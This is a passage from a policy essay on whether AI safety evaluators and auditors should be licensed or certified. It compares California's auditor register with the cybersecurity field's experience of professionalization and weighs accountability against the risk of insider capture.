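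Business groups objected to the bill for a different reason. Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called a draft premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and said a register would therefore create distrust. The final bill partly allows for this lack of standards, requiring auditors to follow widely recognised ones only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

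### What cybersecurity did

Cybersecurity faced the same choice earlier. Like AI safety, it was a young, fast-changing field that had too few workers and owed much to self-taught people. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) examined whether the United States should make it a profession.

The committee concluded that cybersecurity was too broad to treat as one occupation and was changing too fast for rigid entry rules. In *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the report's closing chapter, it recommended that governments and others professionalize a particular occupation only if it meets two criteria:

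1. The occupation has well-defined characteristics: stable knowledge, stable roles and boundaries, clear career ladders and agreed ethical standards. It need not have all of them, but it is readier the more it has.
2. There is credible evidence of a deficiency, such as poor skills, doubts about practitioners' legitimacy or a lack of accountability, and the proposed measure would remedy it at an acceptable cost.

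The committee also listed possible drawbacks. A new requirement may reduce the supply of workers. A certificate may give employers false certainty and screen out talented people, including self-taught hackers. The standard may be out of date by the time experts agree on it, or discourage people from learning more than it requires.

It found only one convincing case, digital forensics for use in court, where law and procedure define the work narrowly. Even there, two federal agencies disagreed about certification. One wanted all its examiners certified to make their testimony more credible, while the other discouraged certification because a lawyer could use a failed exam to attack a capable expert.

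AI safety as a whole would fail the first criterion today. Methods for testing AI agents are changing quickly, five occupations claim parts of the work, and no career ladder or code covers the whole field. There is little evidence on the second criterion, because nobody has shown that employed safety researchers make mistakes that an exam would prevent. Compliance auditing is the nearest equivalent to digital forensics, since the law defines its purpose. But forensic examiners already had accepted techniques to be tested on, and the Chamber of Commerce argued reasonably that AI auditors do not.

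Certification has spread in cybersecurity but has not become a general licence to practise. The US Defense Department used to require a particular certification for some staff, but a manual it adopted in 2023 also accepts education or training as a basic qualification. In Britain, the UK Cyber Security Council now manages chartered titles. ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?* reports that supporters value these titles because they give employers assurance and workers a recognised career framework. *Professionalizing Cybersecurity* goes further, proposing a national association modelled on those of American doctors and lawyers, which would set standards and prescribe training.

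Self-taught people could still apply for the hacking posts at the Alan Turing Institute and AISI, where a certificate could help an applicant but was not required. This resembles the National Research Council's suggestion that encouraging such credentials may be better than requiring them.

### The case for credentials

Closure theorists explain how credentials benefit an occupation's members, but credentials can also benefit the public. LSE's *College majors can help unlock certain jobs* (2024) notes that a credential offers some indication of quality and also gives people already in the occupation a way to control how many others enter.

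The most obvious public benefit of licensing is accountability. A doctor who endangers patients can lose the right to practise, while a safety researcher who hides a bad result for one employer can look for work with another. A licence can also make someone responsible for a judgement. The National Academies give the example of a civil engineer who approves a bridge design and can state with some certainty that the bridge will stand under given conditions.

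No evaluator can yet give a comparable assurance about an advanced AI model, so a licence to certify models as safe would imply knowledge its holders don't have. But misconduct is easier to define than safety. A regulator can punish an evaluator for concealing a result or testing a friend's product without first settling what a safe model is. California has done roughly this by regulating auditors' conduct but not their education. The same approach would suit evaluators elsewhere, although the gap in California's rules on later employment should be closed.

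Supporters of the register also appeal to public trust. According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. But investors trust those statements partly because accountants share detailed standards, which AI auditors would still have to develop.

Credentials can also stop one community from capturing a field. Work in Progress points out that where an occupation has no licence, employers tend to choose newcomers through social networks or personal taste, and people without connections lose out. AI safety is vulnerable to this because its fellowships rely heavily on insiders' references. A public exam would let a railway engineer or a statistician who knows nobody in the field prove their ability. *The Sheltering Effect of Occupational Closure?*, which uses records of all Norwegian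 employees, found that licensing strongly reduced the pay gap between immigrants and the majority within the same occupation, but this finding doesn't cover people whom the licence kept out.

Whether an exam offers such protection depends on who writes it. If the first examiners all came from the same few fellowships, they would probably test the topics those fellowships teach, and outsiders would face the same preferences as before, now made official. A certification body for AI evaluators would need to recruit examiners from several of the competing occupations and publish how candidates from each background scored.
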